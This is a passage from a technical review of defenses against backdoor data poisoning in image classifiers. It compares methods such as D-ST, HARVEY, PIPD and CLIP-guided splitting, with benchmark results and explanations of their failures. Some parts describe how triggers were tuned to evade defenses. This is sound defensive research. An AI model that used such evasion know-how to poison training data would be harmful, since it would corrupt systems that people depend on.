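| Those of the clean group (D-ST) | 92.8 / 0 | 91.8 / 0 | 89.2 / 2.1 | 90.5 / 6.4 |
| All, including false ones | 93.0 / 0 | 94.2 / 0 | 93.7 / 0.7 | 94.7 / 98.3 |

Using the clean group's labels raised accuracy by 6 to 9 points over using no labels. Withholding the other labels helped only against the two clean-label attacks. In all five tests with dirty-label attacks, an extractor trained on every label was at least as accurate as D-ST's and had an equal or lower attack success rate.

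This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, whose defense failed completely when the extractor had learned from the false labels. But that version then trained on a trusted pool full of poisoned images. In D-ST, the last layer learns only from images that passed the rotation test, and it also unlearns the images most likely to be poisoned. Even if the extractor detects the trigger, the last layer can learn not to connect it with the target label.

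The zeros in the table also point to this explanation. Ordinary mistakes alone should produce a rate of about 0.7%, so a rate of exactly zero suggests that the model avoids the target label whenever it detects the trigger, even if it doesn't recognize the truck.

Chen and colleagues' second method, D-BR, starts from a backdoored model and alternates between one epoch of unlearning on the 2,500 "poisoned" images and one epoch of ordinary training on the 10,000 "clean" ones. It uses no unlabeled images. It needs the uncertain images less because its starting model has already learned from all 50,000 images with their labels. On CIFAR-10, D-BR averaged 92.4% accuracy and a 0.3% attack success rate, better than D-ST on both measures. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was more than five points higher than D-ST's.

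They also used D-BR to test the rotation score. Sorting by that score kept the attack success rate below 0.5% for four attacks, while sorting by ABL's loss left it at 24.7% under Blended. Sorting by symmetric cross-entropy failed against three of the four attacks. This would be expected if they computed that loss with the same backdoored model, because such a model gives poisoned images a low loss rather than a high one.

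### 2023: a sacrificed network and a second trigger

Zhu, Wang and colleagues first presented their defense at the ICCV conference in 2023 and describe it in *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024). The defense trains two networks. The "victim" learns the backdoor and sorts the images for the "beneficiary", which the defender keeps.

The victim identifies suspicious images by the entropy of its own predictions, −Σ p_k log p_k, rather than by the loss. Entropy does not depend on the given label, and it is low when nearly all the probability falls on one class. Early in training, a network's predictions are confident for triggered images but not for most clean ones, so low entropy marks an image as suspicious. After one epoch on the whole dataset, the victim trains only on the suspicious images, which strengthens its response to the trigger and slows its learning of everything else.

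The beneficiary trains on the trusted images for 100 epochs, then on both pools for another 100. In the second half, it guesses a label for each suspicious image, and the defender corrects the guess:

training target = guessed label − victim's probabilities, with negative values set to zero

Suppose the victim model assigns a truck image containing the trigger a probability of 0.98 for "bird", the attacker's target label. If the beneficiary model also predicts "bird", the training target for that class shrinks to 0.02, so the wrong prediction has almost no effect. If it predicts "truck", the training target is nearly unchanged.

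Zhu and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and added the parts of the defense one at a time. Their AttentionMix method blends the part of an image that the network responds to most strongly with the same part of another image, which tends to damage triggers. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Version | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted images only | 10.0 | 76.7 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
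| With AttentionMix | 0.4 | 1.4 | 25.2 | 50.0 |
| With unlabeled suspicious images too | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 28.8 |
| With corrected guesses for those images | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Full method, which also corrects the trusted labels | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Training on the trusted images alone failed against three of the four attacks because the victim network had missed too many poisoned images. Adding the suspicious images without their labels almost eliminated the remaining WaNet backdoor, but worked less well against the input-aware attack until the defender corrected the guessed labels. Under BadNets, where little or no backdoor remained, adding the unlabeled images slightly raised the attack success rate. Zhu and colleagues attribute such increases to triggered images for which the beneficiary network guessed the target label.

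The full method kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at about 94%. On a 12-class ImageNet subset, none of the four attacks succeeded more than 2% of the time.

*Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue, ICCV 2023) adds a second backdoor to counter the attacker's. The defender selects 5% of the training images as suspicious, usually by ABL's loss, and guesses a new label for each. If the new label differs from the given one, the defender adopts it and stamps a 2-by-2-pixel patch in the corner of the image. The defender then trains the network normally on the whole dataset, so that the stamp overrides the attacker's trigger. When the model is in use, the defender stamps every image before classifying it.

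The attacker's backdoor stays in the model, so the model is unprotected if someone uses it without the stamp. With the stamp, five attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 0.5% of the time on average, and accuracy was 92.4%. The defender can also classify each image with and without the stamp and reject it if the answers differ. Under each of the five attacks, the model then rejected or correctly classified more than 99% of triggered images.

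This defense needs to find enough poisoned images to teach the second rule, but not all of them. When Liu and colleagues poisoned 20% of the data with BadNets and selected only 1% as suspicious, the attack succeeded 78.7% of the time, compared with 1.3% when they selected 5%. The guessed labels can be fairly inaccurate if most of the selected images are poisoned, but wrong guesses reduce accuracy if many are clean.

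### 2024: sorting in rounds

In *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense*, Chen, Wu and Zhou (2024), a different group from the one that designed D-ST, tried to separate poisoned images from clean ones nearly perfectly. Their method, PIPD, begins with ABL's loss but uses it only to pick the 1% of images with the lowest loss as probably poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss as probably clean.

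PIPD then searches the backdoored network for channels that respond to the trigger. A channel is one of a layer's feature maps, and each responds to a particular pattern. For each channel, the defender sets a threshold three standard deviations above the average response to the probably clean images, then subtracts it from the strongest response to the probably poisoned ones. The channels with the largest differences become the detectors. The defender adds up their responses to each training image and uses the totals to split the dataset into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group.

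PIPD adds the low-scoring images to the clean group and starts the procedure again, repeating this eight times. A larger clean group gives a better estimate of how clean images normally behave, which helps PIPD choose the right channels. It then trains on the clean images and unlearns the poisoned ones, but stops unlearning an image once the model no longer predicts its given label. Stopping then avoids much of the accuracy loss that ABL's unlearning causes.

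Chen and colleagues report that PIPD found 99.95% of poisoned images on average across seven attacks and wrongly isolated 0.06% of clean ones. At those rates, in a 5% dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, PIPD would miss about one poisoned image and wrongly isolate about 30 clean ones. DBD and ASD set aside far more clean images. Across nine attacks, PIPD's accuracy averaged 94.5% and its attack success rate averaged 0.4%.

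The repetition was essential at a 20% poisoning rate. After one round, the final model had a 99.8% attack success rate under BadNets and 98.7% under Blended. A second round brought BadNets down to 0.5% but left Blended at 50.5%, and a third brought Blended down to 0.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to PIPD isolating fewer clean images by mistake. But isolating clean images would not alone leave a backdoor, so the first round probably also missed many poisoned ones.

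### 2025: HARVEY learns the backdoor on purpose

Zhao and Wressnegger presented HARVEY at the AI conference AAAI in 2025 and posted the full text with its appendix in July 2026. They argue that a model can learn to recognize poisoned images far more easily than clean ones, because poisoned images share one trigger and one label, while clean images span ten classes and include difficult examples. HARVEY therefore trains a model to be as strongly backdoored as possible and uses it to sort the data. It measures the loss with the reverse term of symmetric cross-entropy, which equals C(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the image's given label and C is a constant.

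In the first stage, the defender trains an ordinary model for 20 epochs on the whole dataset and selects the half of the images with the lowest loss. Most of the poisoned images should be in this half, because the model has learned the trigger. The defender then discards the model.

In the second stage, the defender trains a new model from scratch in 20 rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Train the model for ten epochs on the selected images, using ABL's loss with a threshold of 0.01 so that it does not fit the clean ones among them too closely.
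2. Train it for one epoch to unlearn the images that the last split classed as clean, but only those that it still classifies according to their labels.
3. Compute the loss of every image in the dataset, and class those below C/2 as poisoned and the rest as clean.
4. Select the half of the "poisoned" images with the lowest loss for the next round, and add a few low-loss images from any class that has almost disappeared.

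Each round concentrates the poisoned images further. The gap between the losses of poisoned and clean images widens as the model responds more strongly to the trigger and gets worse at classifying ordinary birds and trucks. The split stabilizes after about ten rounds.

The last model is too strongly backdoored to reliably separate clean images of the target class from poisoned ones. If the target label is "bird", it also gives most real birds a low loss, so they end up among the poisoned images. A model trained on the remaining data would learn little about birds.

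The third stage recovers these images by splitting the "poisoned" group again with the model from the first round, which was less biased toward the target label than later models. Images with a high loss under this model go back to the clean set. Zhao and Wressnegger call this step meta-splitting, although it differs from ASD's meta-split, which compares losses before and after an epoch of training. When they used models from later rounds instead, HARVEY recovered fewer clean images and accuracy fell.

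In the fourth stage, the defender discards every image still classed as poisoned and trains a new model on the rest for 100 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy. The new model doesn't train on the discarded images, even as unlabeled data.

The table shows results against six attacks. The poisoning rate was 10% in the dirty-label tests, and the clean-label test altered half or all of the target class. All figures are percentages. The averages are calculated from the individual results and do not always match those Zhao and Wressnegger print.

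| Dataset and network | Accuracy, no defense | Accuracy, HARVEY | Average ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.8 | 93.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-16-1 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 57.0 | 57.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

HARVEY worked on WRN-16-1, a much smaller network than ResNet-18, and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, as one would expect if sorting requires a model to learn only the trigger. The highest rate in these tests is below 2%, but elsewhere in the appendix WaNet reached 2.2% on VGG-11 and 2.6% when the attacker also tried to mislead the sorting.

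In that second test, the attacker replaced some clean images with many copies of a single photograph. The network learned the repeated photograph as easily as a trigger, and HARVEY isolated more clean images by mistake. Accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, but none of the six backdoors survived.

HARVEY finds almost all the poisoned images but also discards many clean ones. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it isolated 99.7% of poisoned images on average, but about a third of the images it isolated were clean. Under BadNets, it discarded roughly 4,000 clean images along with the 5,000 poisoned ones. This loss matters little when 41,000 images remain, but at a 20% poisoning rate, accuracy under Blended and WaNet fell below 90%. On clean CIFAR-10 data, HARVEY's accuracy was 93.8%, less than 0.1 percentage points below that of ordinary training.

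In ablation tests on four attacks, accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% when Zhao and Wressnegger sorted by cross-entropy instead of the reverse term. Without the unlearning step, accuracy was between 81% and 88%, and the attack success rate rose to as much as 8.1%. The whole procedure took 57 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 31 minutes for training without a defense.

### 2025: CLIP as an outside judge

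A defender could also use a model that has never been trained on the poisoned dataset to check whether a label fits an image. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP for this, a public model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify images without further training if the defender supplies the class names.

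The word "entropy" in the title is misleading. The score is −log p, where p is the probability that CLIP assigns to the image's given label, so it is the ordinary cross-entropy loss computed with CLIP instead of the victim network. Unlike the victim network's entropy in Zhu and colleagues' method, it depends on the given label. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and keep the name because earlier papers on backdoor defense used it.

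CLIP still classifies a triggered truck labeled "bird" as a truck, so it gives the image a high loss. But the poisoned images in a clean-label attack have correct labels, so CLIP gives them a low loss. The defender therefore computes a second loss with a model trained on the suspicious dataset for five epochs and, as in ABL, treats a low loss from that model as a sign of poisoning.

With the default settings, the defender sorts the images by their rank on both losses:

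- An image is "triggered" if it is among the 10% with the highest loss under CLIP or the 10% with the lowest loss under the suspicious model.
- An image is "clean" if it is outside the top 20% under CLIP and outside the bottom 20% under the suspicious model.
- The defender leaves out all other images.

About 70% of the data ends up in the clean group. The triggered group must contain between 5,000 and 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. In a 5% attack, at most 2,500 images in the triggered group carry the trigger, so at least half of the group is clean. Unlearning the whole group would teach the model to reject thousands of correct labels.

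Xu and colleagues do not use semi-supervised learning such as MixMatch. They finish training the suspicious model normally, backdoor included, and then fine-tune it with three losses:

total loss = cross-entropy on the clean group + 0.025 × unlearning loss on the triggered group + 0.0005 × distance from CLIP's predictions on the triggered group

The unlearning loss is the sum of log p for the given labels, so reducing it makes the model less likely to predict them. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's class probabilities and CLIP's, which replace the discarded label as the training target for a suspicious image. As in MixMatch, this target is a guess, but it comes from CLIP instead of the model being trained, so the model's own mistakes cannot become its training targets even if it still responds to the trigger.

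Xu and colleagues tested 11 attacks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged 93.2% and the attack success rate averaged 0.2%, with a maximum of 0.7% for the input-aware attack. Sorting and fine-tuning took less than three minutes, after about 17 minutes of ordinary training.

The next table shows how much each loss contributed, averaged over four categories of attack.

| Losses used in fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | ASR |
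|---|---|---|
| Clean group only | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Clean group and unlearning | 93.0% | 53.5% |
| Clean group and CLIP's predictions | 92.9% | 13.5% |
| All three | 93.1% | 0.1% |

Fine-tuning on the clean group alone left most of the backdoor in place, even though that group should contain few poisoned images. This is consistent with HARVEY's results, because HARVEY trains a new model on its clean images, while Xu and colleagues start from one that already has the backdoor. Fine-tuning that model on clean images does little to change its response to the trigger. Training it on the suspicious images with the labels CLIP predicts changes that response directly.

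The defense depends on CLIP being somewhat accurate on the task. Xu and colleagues added noise to CLIP's output until its accuracy was only 11.6% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, where random guessing would score 1% and 0.5%. The attack success rate still stayed at or below 5%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits, CLIP's accuracy was 13.4%, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. The BPP attack, which slightly changes an image's colors, succeeded every time on this dataset. The defense still stopped Blended and limited a clean-label attack to 8.6% on SVHN, because the suspicious model's loss revealed both attacks.

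SVHN was the only one of the 17 datasets in this test on which an attack completely defeated the defense. The next highest attack success rate was 12.4%, for BPP on a dataset of cat and dog breeds. The defense could also fail for a hospital with unusual scans, since they may be unlike anything in CLIP's training data. The hospital could roughly estimate how well CLIP recognizes its scans by comparing CLIP's predictions with the given labels, provided that most of the labels are correct.

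CLIP was trained on web data that an attacker could have poisoned. Xu and colleagues tried three backdoored versions of CLIP, including one with the same trigger and target label as the suspicious dataset. In every case the defense removed the dataset's backdoor and did not pass on CLIP's. But they tested only the simple BadNets trigger, which a defense can detect from the suspicious model's loss without using CLIP. A subtler trigger shared by both models would be a harder test.

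### 2025: no seeds, and an extra class

Two other 2025 defenses also combine several models or signals. *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) aims to work without slow feature extraction or the clean seed images that ASD needs. It sorts the images in two ways, by their content and by their losses. The content-based sort uses open-set recognition, which spots images that belong to none of the known classes. Like ASD, the method tries to keep the labels of hard clean images. Shen and colleagues report an average improvement of more than 20% over earlier defenses on a rating that combines the drop in attack success rate with any loss of accuracy.

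Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation*, sort the data with several backdoored models and one benign model. They then give all the suspicious images a new "trap" label that belongs to no real class. The final model learns to assign anything with the trigger to the trap class instead of the attacker's target. Like Liu and colleagues' stamp, the trap helps the defender by exploiting how easily networks learn triggers. The model does not identify the truck behind the trigger, but a user who sees the trap label knows something is wrong with the image.

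### Whether the suspicious images are still needed

Liu and colleagues argued in 2023 that filtering is usually not enough, because a few missed images can preserve the backdoor. Zhao and Wressnegger concluded the opposite for HARVEY. They replaced its last stage with MixMatch, which used the isolated images as unlabeled data, and compared the two versions on CIFAR-10. The number of missed images in the table is calculated from the share that HARVEY isolated.

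| Attack | Poisoned images missed, out of 5,000 | ASR with suspicious images discarded | ASR with them kept as unlabeled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Blended | 0 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Input-aware | 0 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| WaNet | 73 | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Keeping the images lowered the attack success rate in all four cases, but there was little room for improvement because only the WaNet rate was clearly above the roughly 0.7% expected from ordinary mistakes. Accuracy was 0.4 points lower on average with MixMatch, and training took six times as long. Zhao and Wressnegger decided the benefit was not worth the time.

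Missing 73 images, as HARVEY did under WaNet, may not always be harmless. In Wang, Karami and colleagues' test, 32 missed BadNets images were enough to preserve the backdoor. A filter has to catch more than 99.3% of 5,000 poisoned images to leave fewer than 32, and HARVEY caught 98.5% under WaNet.

HARVEY may benefit from a link between how hard a trigger is to learn and how hard its images are to find. A network learns the BadNets square from very few images, and for the same reason those images are easy to find with a backdoored model. WaNet's warped images are harder to find, but an attacker also needs more of them to create a backdoor. If this link holds in general, the images that a filter misses will tend to be less dangerous. Li and colleagues made a similar argument about triggers that a network learns slowly.

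Zhu and colleagues' results show that a defender with a weaker filter cannot rely on this link. With filtering alone, their victim network missed enough WaNet and input-aware images that both attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Unlabeled training then helped a lot, although stopping the input-aware attack also required correcting the guesses.

A defender cannot tell which situation applies, because counting the missed images would require knowing which images are poisoned. Keeping the suspicious images is therefore a precaution against a bad split, though it slows training and carries some risk of wrong guesses. Zhao and Wressnegger's comparison provides little evidence about how useful this precaution is, since HARVEY's splits were already nearly perfect. A better test would be to leave a known number of poisoned images in the trusted pool, say 50, 100 and 200, and train on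 that pool with and without the suspicious images.

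## 2022 to 2026: results when other groups ran the defenses

The designers of a defense choose which attacks to test and know how to set up their own method, so other researchers may not get results as good. Most outside tests are of DBD. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) reports attack success rates between 0.95% and 1.96% for six attacks against DBD, close to what Huang and colleagues found. Two larger sets of tests, by the BackdoorBench team and by Gao and colleagues, include both near-perfect results and complete failures. Their results sometimes differ for the same attack on the same dataset.

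### What BackdoorBench standardizes

*BackdoorBench*, first released in 2022, is a shared code base for running backdoor attacks and defenses under the same conditions. Wu, Chen and colleagues argued that researchers were testing new methods on too few models and datasets, with settings too different to compare. They ran 8 attacks against 9 defenses, and also without a defense, at 5 poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, on 5 networks and 4 datasets, for a total of 8,000 combinations.

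Baoyuan Wu, who leads the project, also co-wrote DBD and D-ST. The benchmark is therefore not fully independent of either defense, but his involvement makes it unlikely to be biased against them.

Every attack in the benchmark targets class 0, which is "airplane" on CIFAR-10. Besides clean accuracy and attack success rate, Wu and colleagues measure robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. A model that rarely labels triggered images "airplane" has a low attack success rate, but its robust accuracy may also be low if it assigns them to other wrong classes.

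The benchmark also uses fixed settings for each defense. According to the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, Wu and colleagues use the values recommended by a method's designers where these exist. Otherwise they look for values that reproduce a published result and keep them for all other tests. They argue that searching for the best settings in every test would be misleading, because defenders have no guidance on how to find them in practice. This is a reasonable way to judge a defense that people will use without tuning, but it may understate how well the defense can work on a network that needs different settings.

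The benchmark's version of DBD runs SimCLR for 100 epochs, trains the final layer for 10 and keeps the labels of half the images, as Huang and colleagues did. The benchmark's general settings specify 100 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, so the MixMatch stage was apparently about half as long as the original 190 epochs.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, extended the code to 16 attacks and 27 defenses, and tested 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defenses. DBD and D-ST are among the 27, but ASD is not. The new edition also has a defense effectiveness rating, which combines security and accuracy:

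rating = (1 + fall in attack success rate − fall in clean accuracy) ÷ 2

Both falls are fractions between 0 and 1, and a rise counts as zero. A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5. With the 2022 results at a 10% poisoning rate, DBD would score 0.96 against BadNets. It would score only 0.38 against Blended, because there it lowered accuracy by 24 points without stopping the attack.

### DBD on CIFAR-10

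The table gives results for DBD on CIFAR-10 from Gao and colleagues and from the 2022 benchmark. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent. The low-frequency attack is a dirty-label attack that covers the whole image with a smooth pattern, filtered to remove the sharp details that make many other triggers easy to detect.

| Study and network | Poisoning rate | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-aware | Sample-specific | Low-frequency |
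|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 5% | 92.3 / 0.8 | 91.7 / 0.7 | 91.4 / 0 | 91.6 / 100 | 83.2 / 0.5 | Not tested |
| BackdoorBench, PreAct-ResNet18 | 5% | 87.7 / 2.1 | 75.0 / 100 | 72.2 / 9.9 | 76.2 / 6.1 | 72.2 / 11.3 | 84.0 / 15.7 |
| BackdoorBench, PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 89.7 / 1.3 | 69.9 / 100 | 80.9 / 6.6 | 78.6 / 8.5 | 63.5 / 99.5 | 51.0 / 99.7 |
| BackdoorBench, DenseNet-161 | 10% | 67.4 / 15.2 | 56.7 / 99.5 | 65.3 / 11.0 | 74.1 / 77.5 | 67.3 / 97.6 | 59.6 / 98.3 |
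| BackdoorBench, MobileNetV3-Large | 10% | 57.2 / 86.8 | 51.7 / 99.6 | 58.7 / 12.3 | 50.0 / 100 | 53.9 / 97.9 | 51.4 / 99.4 |
| BackdoorBench, EfficientNet-B3 | 10% | 54.4 / 94.3 | 52.1 / 99.9 | 58.8 / 18.4 | 54.1 / 100 | 51.8 / 99.3 | 50.5 / 99.2 |

PreAct-ResNet18 is closely related to the ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues used. At poisoning rates of both 5% and 10%, DBD stopped BadNets on this network but failed completely against Blended. The sample-specific and low-frequency attacks succeeded 11% and 16% of the time, respectively, at the 5% rate, but almost every time at 10%.

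DBD also lowers accuracy far more in the benchmark than in Huang and colleagues' tests. At a 5% poisoning rate, PreAct-ResNet18 averaged 92.7% accuracy over the six attacks without a defense and 77.9% with DBD, a loss of about 15 points. The loss was about 20 points at a 10% poisoning rate. When Gao and colleagues ran DBD themselves, accuracy fell by less than 3 points on average in their main CIFAR-10 tests.

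This low accuracy suggests a problem in the third stage. Huang and colleagues reached about 82% before MixMatch had started, using a frozen extractor and a new final layer. At a 5% poisoning rate, four of the benchmark's six finished models are less accurate than that. Halving the MixMatch stage might explain a small shortfall, but the same settings gave 88% accuracy under BadNets and 72% under WaNet, so training may have been unstable.

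Wu and colleagues did find such instability in DBD's semi-supervised stage on another network, VGG-19 without batch normalization (a step that rescales the outputs of each layer). The CIFAR-10 tables list an accuracy of exactly 10% for this network, with attack success rates of either 0% or 100%. A model that gives the same answer for every image would produce these figures. DBD was stable on VGG-19 with batch normalization, but Wu and colleagues could not explain the difference.

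When DBD stopped an attack, the model usually classified triggered images correctly. For the input-aware attack at a 5% poisoning rate, it correctly classified 76.2% of ordinary images (clean accuracy) and 72.0% of triggered ones (robust accuracy). For BadNets, the figures were 87.7% and 87.0%. But under the low-frequency attack, robust accuracy was 11 points below clean accuracy, so the trigger still had some effect.

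Results were worse on the other networks. Leaving out VGG-19, the benchmark has 24 combinations of network and dirty-label attack at a 10% poisoning rate. In 17 of them, the attack succeeded more than 75% of the time. Accuracy was mostly between 50% and 67%. Some of these networks had low accuracy even without a defense, because Wu and colleagues trained them from scratch with a basic procedure. EfficientNet-B3, for example, reached only 65% on clean CIFAR-10.

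On EfficientNet-B3, DBD appears to have created backdoors. Ordinary training on the BadNets dataset gave an attack success rate of 9.5%, so the attack had largely failed without any defense. After DBD, the rate was 94.3%, and for the sample-specific attack it rose from 24.4% to 99.3%. DBD trains the network for longer and in a different way, which may be why the network learned triggers that it otherwise would not have.

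All of these results come from single runs, so another random seed might have turned some of the failures into successes, or the reverse. Wu and colleagues repeated their main comparison of poisoning rates with five seeds, but it did not include DBD.

### More poison helps ABL and hurts DBD

Poisoning more of the data has opposite effects on ABL and DBD. The next table gives attack success rates (%) from the 2022 benchmark for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

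| Attack | ABL, 5% poisoned | ABL, 10% | DBD, 5% | DBD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Blended | 0 | 0.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WaNet | 95.2 | 0 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Input-aware | 92.6 | 90.2 | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| Sample-specific | 0.1 | 0 | 11.3 | 99.5 |
| Low-frequency | 98.0 | 0.2 | 15.7 | 99.7 |

ABL failed against three attacks at a 5% poisoning rate and one at 10%, while DBD failed against one at 5% and three at 10%. ABL isolates the images that a network learns fastest, and a network learns a trigger faster when more images carry it. Wu and colleagues found that, under the label-consistent attack, none of the 500 images ABL isolated at the 5% rate were poisoned, but all 500 were at the 10% rate.

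DBD has no such advantage, because false labels look less suspicious as they become more common. That alone should weaken the sorting gradually, so the jump from 11% to 99.5% for the sample-specific attack fits better with DBD's repeated sorting reinforcing its early mistakes.

These results conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that DBD still worked with 20% of the data poisoned. The 2024 edition broadly supports the benchmark's earlier result. Wu and colleagues found that most attacks on DBD, D-ST and D-BR succeeded more often as the poisoning rate rose. They suggest that defenses that divide up the training images miss more poisoned ones when there are more of them.

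This trend is the main outside evidence on D-ST. It makes the 10% poisoning rate in Chen and colleagues' own experiments, the highest rate in the benchmark, a fairly demanding test. D-ST also unlearns a fixed 5% of the images, so at higher poisoning rates more triggered images fall outside that group.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes parts of a trained model that react strongly to small changes in their weights. At a 5% poisoning rate, it kept the success rate of the same six attacks at or below 12.0%, with accuracy between 86% and 92%. ANP was better overall than DBD on this network, but it had 5% of the clean training data, while DBD had no clean images.

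### Gao and colleagues' tests of DBD

Gao and colleagues wanted to show that ASD improves on DBD, so they had a reason to look for DBD's weaknesses. They ran DBD with what they describe as its default settings and still got good results in most cases. The table covers three other datasets, all at a 5% poisoning rate. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

| Attack | GTSRB | ImageNet, 30 classes | VGGFace2, 30 people |
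|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.4 / 0 | 81.9 / 0.3 | 91.6 / 0.4 |
| Blended | 91.5 / 99.9 | 82.3 / 100 | 91.5 / 0.7 |
| WaNet | 89.6 / 0 | 80.6 / 9.8 | 89.1 / 0.8 |
| Input-aware | 90.9 / 100 | 83.1 / 0 | 90.1 / 2.5 |
| Refool | 91.4 / 0.4 | 82.5 / 0.1 | 91.2 / 0.3 |

Including CIFAR-10, DBD failed completely in four tests, against Blended on GTSRB and ImageNet and against the input-aware attack on GTSRB and CIFAR-10. No attack succeeded more than 0.3% of the time in the label-consistent tests, and DBD also held an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10 to a 0.2% success rate.

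A defender could not have detected the failures by measuring accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the model on which the input-aware attack always succeeded had an accuracy of 91.6%, slightly higher than the 91.4% of the model on which WaNet never succeeded.

DBD lost the most accuracy on traffic signs, where it averaged 90.8%, compared with 97.4% without a defense. SimCLR may be part of the reason. It trains the extractor to ignore flips and color changes, but arrow direction and color help distinguish traffic signs.

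### Why the same attack gives different results

The clearest conflict is over the Blended attack on a 30-class subset of ImageNet. Huang and colleagues report that it succeeded against DBD 0.16% of the time, while Gao and colleagues report 100%. Both groups used ResNet-18, a random noise pattern and a 5% poisoning rate. Both studies' CIFAR-10 results also conflict with those in BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues. Gao and colleagues found that DBD stopped Blended but failed against the input-aware attack, while Wu and colleagues found the opposite on a very similar network.

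Gao and colleagues blame DBD's second stage, which trains the final layer for ten epochs on every label in the dataset, including the false ones. They argue that this can plant the backdoor. As evidence, they measured how many poisoned images entered the trusted pool under the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10. The "split rate" peaked during training at 9.2% for DBD and 1.1% for ASD.

If 9.2% is the share of the trusted pool that was poisoned, the pool contained 2,300 of the 2,500 poisoned images at its worst. That would fit a model that assigns the target label to every image with the trigger, since nearly all of the poisoned images would then have a low loss. If 9.2% is the share of the poisoned images that entered the pool, the pool contained only 230 of them. In either case, the rate is a maximum over the whole run, so it shows that the sorting failed at some point, but not whether the second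 stage caused the failure or the third stage made a small initial error much worse.

Two other facts weaken the explanation. First, DBD goes through the same second stage in every test, yet it usually works. A final layer on a frozen extractor can respond to a trigger only if the features already carry some trace of it, so when DBD fails, the features must have picked up that trace in the first stage. Second, Gao and colleagues use a short version of the same step themselves. In the variant of ASD that takes its seeds from ImageNet, they freeze the extractor and train the final layer on the whole poisoned dataset for one epoch. The finished models had attack success rates of 3.5% or less. One epoch is less risky than ten, but this result suggests that training on the false labels is not enough to plant a lasting backdoor.

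A better test would be to count the input-aware attack's poisoned images in the first trusted pool, before any semi-supervised training. This count, which Huang and colleagues made for three other attacks, would show which stage fails.

Differences in trigger strength probably explain part of the conflict between the results for Blended on CIFAR-10. Huang et al. and Gao et al. overlay the Hello Kitty picture at 10% opacity, while BackdoorBench uses 20%. A stronger overlay is more likely to leave a trace in SimCLR's features.

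Another experiment by Gao and colleagues supports this. They designed a trigger to evade ASD, using a model trained on clean data to optimize a pattern over the whole image. The pattern was meant to keep the poisoned images from changing the model much during training, so that their loss would fall no faster than that of clean images. They limited how far the pattern could change each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, and also tried it against DBD and ABL.

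| Largest change per pixel | ASR under ABL | ASR under DBD | ASR under ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 32 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

DBD stopped the three weaker versions and failed completely against the strongest, whose change of 32 is about 12.5% of the full brightness range. An overlay can change a pixel by at most 10% of that range at 10% opacity, and by at most 20% at 20% opacity. The strongest version therefore falls between the Blended setting that DBD resisted on CIFAR-10 and the one that it did not, although an optimized pattern and a cartoon are not directly comparable.

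Both studies used 10% opacity, so opacity cannot explain their conflicting ImageNet results. But they used different subsets of ImageNet, with 38,939 training images in one and 38,859 in the other. The attacks in Gao and colleagues' tests were also stronger before any defense, with Blended succeeding 99.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% in Huang and colleagues' tests.

Gao and colleagues' much longer SimCLR stage also gives the extractor more time to learn to use a fixed noise pattern to tell images apart. But the length of this stage cannot be the whole explanation, because DBD stopped Blended in their equally long runs on VGGFace2 and CIFAR-10, and it failed in BackdoorBench's CIFAR-10 tests, where the stage lasted only 100 epochs.

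In the input-aware attack, the attacker trains a network to generate a trigger for each image, so the triggers differ between studies that train their own generators. Gao and colleagues built a generator from the original description and used it to poison the dataset in advance. Some generators may produce triggers that survive SimCLR's cropping and recoloring better than others. That could explain why the attack always succeeded in Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test but only 6% of the time in the benchmark, even though both used a 5% poisoning rate.

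### How long training takes

Gao and colleagues timed ABL, DBD and ASD on the same hardware for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, DBD took 45,850 seconds and ASD took 9,990, so ASD was 4.6 times as fast. On ImageNet, ASD was more than eight times as fast as DBD. But SimCLR took up most of DBD's time, because Gao and colleagues ran it for ten times as many epochs as Huang and colleagues did. The last column of the table divides the SimCLR time by ten and leaves the times for the other stages unchanged.

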